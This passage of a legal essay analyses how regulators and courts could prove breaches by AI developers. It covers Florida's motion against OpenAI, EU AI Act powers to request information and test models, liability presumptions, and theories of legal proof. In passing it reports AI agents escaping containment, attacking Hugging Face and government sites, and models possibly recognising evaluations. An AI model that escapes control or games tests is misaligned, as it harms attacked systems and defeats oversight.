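In *Polk County v. Mitchell* (2006), the Florida District Court of Appeal considered a business that allegedly put up illegal "We Buy Homes" signs along roads. The court set out the four requirements in the table, then held that a government enforcing its police power (its general authority to protect the public) automatically meets the first. In such a case, the judge presumes irreparable harm and ignores any other remedy.

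If that presumption covers Uthmeier's suit, he doesn't have to prove that another escape is coming, but he must still prove the other three requirements. The presumption comes from much simpler cases. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien*, which the court relied on in *Mitchell*, the trial judge had already found that the homeowners were breaking local ordinances. OpenAI, by contrast, disputes that it has broken the law.

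The choice of court matters because federal courts are generally less willing than state courts to presume irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the US Supreme Court required even a federal agency to meet the ordinary test when it sought an injunction under a labor statute. A federal judge sent the Florida lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

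#### How strong the request is

Uthmeier's motion cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI allegedly did not know about some of the incidents when they happened (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). These incidents are fairly good evidence of danger, which is relevant to the balance of harms and the public interest.

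They are weaker evidence that Florida will win its lawsuit, which mainly concerns what ChatGPT does to its users and what OpenAI told them. The original complaint predates the July attack. In *Mitchell*, the court repeated an older rule that "every necessary fact" supporting an injunction must appear clearly in the complaint. Unless Florida has added the later incidents, OpenAI can argue that the complaint does not support an order against developing models. The complaint supports the requests about minors and safety claims much better.

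The state also argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the injunction, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported slowing down. In its motion, the state claims that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Altman's statements are evidence that he takes the risk seriously, but he can want rules for the whole industry without admitting that OpenAI has broken existing ones.

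OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The pause makes an order less urgent, but also less burdensome for OpenAI. OpenAI could end the pause at any time, so the judge should not treat it as a substitute for an order.

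Any order would have to describe the acts it forbids in reasonable detail. The phrase "independent third-party guardrails and approval" does not identify who could approve a model or what they should check. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the motion as a request and mentioned no ruling.

California's attorney general would face a slightly different test if he sought a preliminary injunction. The state's Supreme Court set out that test in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) for governments suing under a law that specifically allows injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

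### Proving a breach in the European Union

European Union courts have few rules that exclude evidence. Under their principle of the unfettered evaluation of evidence, a party can generally offer any kind, and the courts mainly consider how reliable it is. In *Goldfish v Commission* (2016), a case about a shrimp cartel, the EU's General Court let the Commission use telephone calls that one participant had secretly recorded.

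The Commission could therefore add the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack directly to its file, although an American judge would probably exclude most of the report as hearsay. It would still have to consider that OpenAI chose the records and could redact the report.

#### What the Commission can demand

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

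A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores the request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking a safety duty, so a developer gains less by withholding a damaging record. California's attorney general, by contrast, has had to argue over whether OpenAI substantially complied with his subpoena.

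If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also use this power to investigate risks across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand whatever access suits the purpose of the evaluation, including to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This can include all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

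That is far more than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, where they could not query the research model that led the attack. It would also make it harder for a developer to tailor a model's behavior to the tests, although the model might still recognize them.

Finding independent experts may be hard because many experienced evaluators test models for developers. The Commission must consider any contract an expert had with any developer in the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not automatically exclude experts who had one.

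#### From suspicion to fine

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the rest of the file without redactions. The engineers who best understand the system may therefore be unable to examine some of the evidence against the developer.

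The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct continued over time. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer that deletes its logs after a year could therefore lose evidence that would have helped it.

The Commission can act much earlier in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest. It can then keep a model off the market after a "prima facie" finding of a breach, meaning one that holds at first sight. The Commission can issue the order itself, and the developer then has to challenge it in court, whereas Florida's attorney general has to persuade a judge before he can stop OpenAI.

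The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. This gives them more control over the amount than an American court usually has when it reviews an agency's finding.

#### Lessons from cartel cases

No court has ruled on a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The closest guide is competition law, where the Commission has long had to prove what companies did from incomplete records.

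The Commission fined wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices at similar times, arguing that they must have coordinated. In *Woodpulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the one plausible explanation. The Court's own experts gave another explanation. Buyers and sellers both wanted prices in advance to limit their risks, and news of each announcement spread quickly because the market was so transparent. The Court annulled the finding that the parallel announcements proved coordination.

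The Commission did better in *Aalborg Portland* (2004), which concerned a cartel of cement makers. The Court of Justice accepted that cartels meet in secret and keep few records, so the Commission will usually find only fragments of evidence. If there is no other plausible explanation, the Commission can infer a breach from "a number of coincidences and indicia" (indirect signs) that fit together, even if no single item proves the whole breach.

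A plausible alternative explanation is a much weaker defense when the Commission has documents. If it has the minutes of a meeting at which rivals fixed prices, a company has to challenge what the minutes show, and an innocent explanation of the prices is not enough.

In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform had sent travel agencies a message about limiting their discounts. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that each agency knew about it. A national court could presume knowledge if other consistent evidence supported it, but had to give each agency a chance to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it had not received the message.

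#### How far these rules would carry over

The Commission would almost certainly bear the burden of proof when seeking to fine an AI developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Competition law expressly places that burden on the Commission, and the presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights should lead to the same result here. Any real doubt would then favor the developer.

The reasoning in *Woodpulp* fits cases that rest only on an incident. A model can escape because the developer broke its duty or because nobody yet knows how to prevent every escape. As long as the second explanation is plausible, the escape alone should not support a fine. If internal notes showed that staff found the escape route and left it open, the case would no longer rest on the escape alone, and the developer would have to respond to the notes. *Eturas* suggests that an alert in a shared queue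 would not by itself prove that managers knew.

The argument from secrecy in *Aalborg Portland* is weaker for AI developers than for cartels, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document their tests and report serious incidents. A missing test report may itself be a breach, so the Commission may not need to infer as much from fragmentary evidence.

Competition cases also limit what the Commission can ask. Under *Orkem* (1989), a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, but does not have to admit a breach. The Commission could ask OpenAI when staff first saw an alert, but probably not why they negligently ignored it. Legal privilege is narrower than in America and covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe. On a strict reading, an incident report prepared for a California law firm would not be privileged.

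The courts may give the Commission some latitude on questions of judgment, such as whether a developer mitigated a risk enough. But under *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, they still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. A developer could use that test to challenge a decision based on ambiguous model tests.

The Hugging Face attack would raise legal problems before any question of proof. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The attack also ended almost three weeks before the power to fine took effect, so OpenAI could object to a fine for it, however good the evidence.

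### Presumptions that shorten the chain

A presumption lets someone prove one fact by proving an easier one. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that trigger the strictest duties. The Commission can therefore rely on computing records instead of testing whether the model is unusually capable. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

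The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage.

Article 9 helps such people get evidence. Once they have made their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Article 10 then provides several presumptions:

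| What has been established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
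| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. In the first case, a person would not need to explain how an AI agent works, because a court would presume the defect from the company's failure to disclose evidence. Unlike the harshest sanctions under US federal Rule 37(e), this presumption does not require proof of intent, although it concerns evidence that the company was ordered to disclose.

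The presumptions apply only to claims over harm to individuals. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used professionally. If an AI agent bought next year deletes someone's family photographs, the owner could use Articles 9 and 10. Hugging Face could not use them for a similar attack on its business systems, and a regulator could not use them to impose a fine.

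The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered more of these cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. A claimant who proved that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, could in some cases have relied on a presumption that the breach caused the output.

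The link between the developer's failure and the harm is often the hardest to prove. A company attacked by escaped agents might be able to show that the developer skipped a required safeguard, but not that the safeguard would have contained the agents. Under the withdrawn proposal, the developer might have had to show that the safeguard would have made no difference. The company must now rely on national law, which varies by country.

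### When several elements are each uncertain

The invented developer broke its promise only if the promise was in the framework on the release date, it covered this model, and nobody ran the test on the final version. If each of these is 70% likely, and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

Each element of a claim can meet the civil standard even when the developer probably did not break its promise. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this conjunction problem in the 1970s to argue that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. American jury instructions list the elements and tell jurors that the plaintiff must prove all of them, which many readers take to mean that each element only needs to be more than 50% likely.

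A court could instead require the whole claim to pass 50%. With three independent elements, each would then have to reach about 79%. Critics find this unfair because a plaintiff would have to prove each element to a higher standard if the legislature had split the same duty into more elements. But a court that ignores the combined probability will knowingly find against defendants who are probably not liable.

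The problem is often smaller in practice because elements are rarely independent. The probability of all three is really:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If one reliable email would establish all three elements, learning that one element is true makes the others more likely. If each element is 70% likely, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how they are related. Many elements are barely in dispute. If the first two are 99% likely and the third is 70% likely, the whole claim is about 69% likely.

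A claim may also have more than one route to success. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the misalignment safeguards were required if the Midas Project read the clause correctly, or if OpenAI's reading was right and the model had long-range autonomy. Someone who gave the Midas Project's reading a 60% chance, and autonomy a 50% chance, would calculate:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Multiplying 60% by 50% would give 30%, but that wrongly treats both as necessary. A judge would decide what the clause means instead of giving it a probability, but an official deciding whether to sue could find this calculation useful.

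### When statistics are the only evidence

Bare statistics cause the opposite problem, since a single statistic can put the probability above 50% and still seem too little to justify a verdict. The earlier example of the company that runs 80% of the local buses is known as the Blue Bus case.

In Cohen's rodeo example, only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid, and nobody recorded which ones. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. If that probability were enough proof, the organizers could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

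One reply is that relying on statistics alone is suspicious when better evidence should exist. If a plaintiff offers only the bus company's market share, a court may wonder why there are no witnesses, schedules or repair records. Their absence could lower the probability below 80%. This reply is sensible for real trials, but it doesn't solve the puzzle if everyone agrees that no other evidence exists.

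The philosopher Martin Smith argues instead that a verdict should rest on evidence that would be abnormal if the claim were false. If an eyewitness wrongly identifies a bus, something must explain the mistake, such as bad light or a lie. If the bus happened to belong to the smaller company, nothing needs explaining. A missing entry in a release log meets Smith's standard, unlike an industry average, because if staff had run the test, something must have malfunctioned for the entry to be missing. But the theory has trouble explaining why courts rely heavily on DNA matches, since an innocent person can match by chance alone.

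Courts sometimes accept statistics, especially when the lack of better evidence is not the plaintiff's fault. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which manufacturer had supplied it. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. The case is a poor fit for AI models with very different safeguards, because the companies had made the drug to the same formula.

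*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) is closer to an audit. Workers at a pork plant sought pay for time they spent putting on protective gear. Their employer had not recorded that time, so the US Supreme Court let them use an average from a sample of videotaped workers. If a developer had kept no record of which releases it tested, a regulator could similarly argue for using a random sample to estimate the number of violations. But *Tyson* was about unpaid wages, and a court might want more proof of each violation before multiplying a penalty.

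### Comparing whole explanations

Law professors Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that both problems come from treating proof as a percentage threshold. In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008), they propose that the decision-maker should instead compare the parties' explanations. In a civil case, the party with the better overall explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecutor wins only if there is a plausible explanation of guilt and the defendant has no plausible explanation of innocence. The Commission had to meet a similar test in *Woodpulp*.

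Comparing explanations seems to avoid the conjunction problem because nobody multiplies the probabilities of the elements. The question is whether the state's account of the skipped test explains the log, the messages and the testimony better than the developer's account does. In the Blue Bus case, market share doesn't explain how the accident happened, so the plaintiff has hardly offered an explanation.

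The law professor Edward Cheng showed in 2013 that one can also use probabilities to compare specific accounts. If three independent elements each have a probability of 70%, the state's full account has a probability of 34%. The developer could say that any one of the elements is false and the others true, but each of those accounts has a probability of only about 15%, so the state's account is the most probable single one.

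Critics answer that the developer did not break its promise if *any* of its accounts is true, and there is a 66% chance that one of them is. A court that always picked the best single account would be wrong in about two such cases out of three. Allen and Pardo allow a defendant to combine alternatives. That seems fair, but the decider then has to judge the combined probability of the alternatives, which brings back much of the original problem.

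The philosopher Larry Laudan raised another objection, that the best available explanation may still be a bad one. Suppose the state claims that managers ordered staff to skip the test, and the developer replies that its logging software lost the record. If both stories are poor, the slightly better one should not be accepted just because it is better. A civil plaintiff needs an account that is good enough to believe and better than its opponent's. Pardo and Allen reply that a decider can reject explanations that are too weak, but someone then has to set that threshold.

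Jurors seem to reason with stories, which supports the theory as a description of trials and shows why it can be risky. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) gave people the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defense's was arranged by witness, 78% chose a guilty verdict. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, 31% did.

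A regulator can use explanations without being misled by how well someone tells them. For the June 27 alert at OpenAI, the regulator could list every serious explanation for why the test continued, including that staff misunderstood the alert, that they reported it and someone overruled them, and that they reasonably thought the route was harmless. The regulator would expect different messages and meeting notes depending on which explanation was true. The regulator can then ask for those records before deciding which explanation to believe, and check whether the explanations that would clear OpenAI are still together more likely than the ones that would not.
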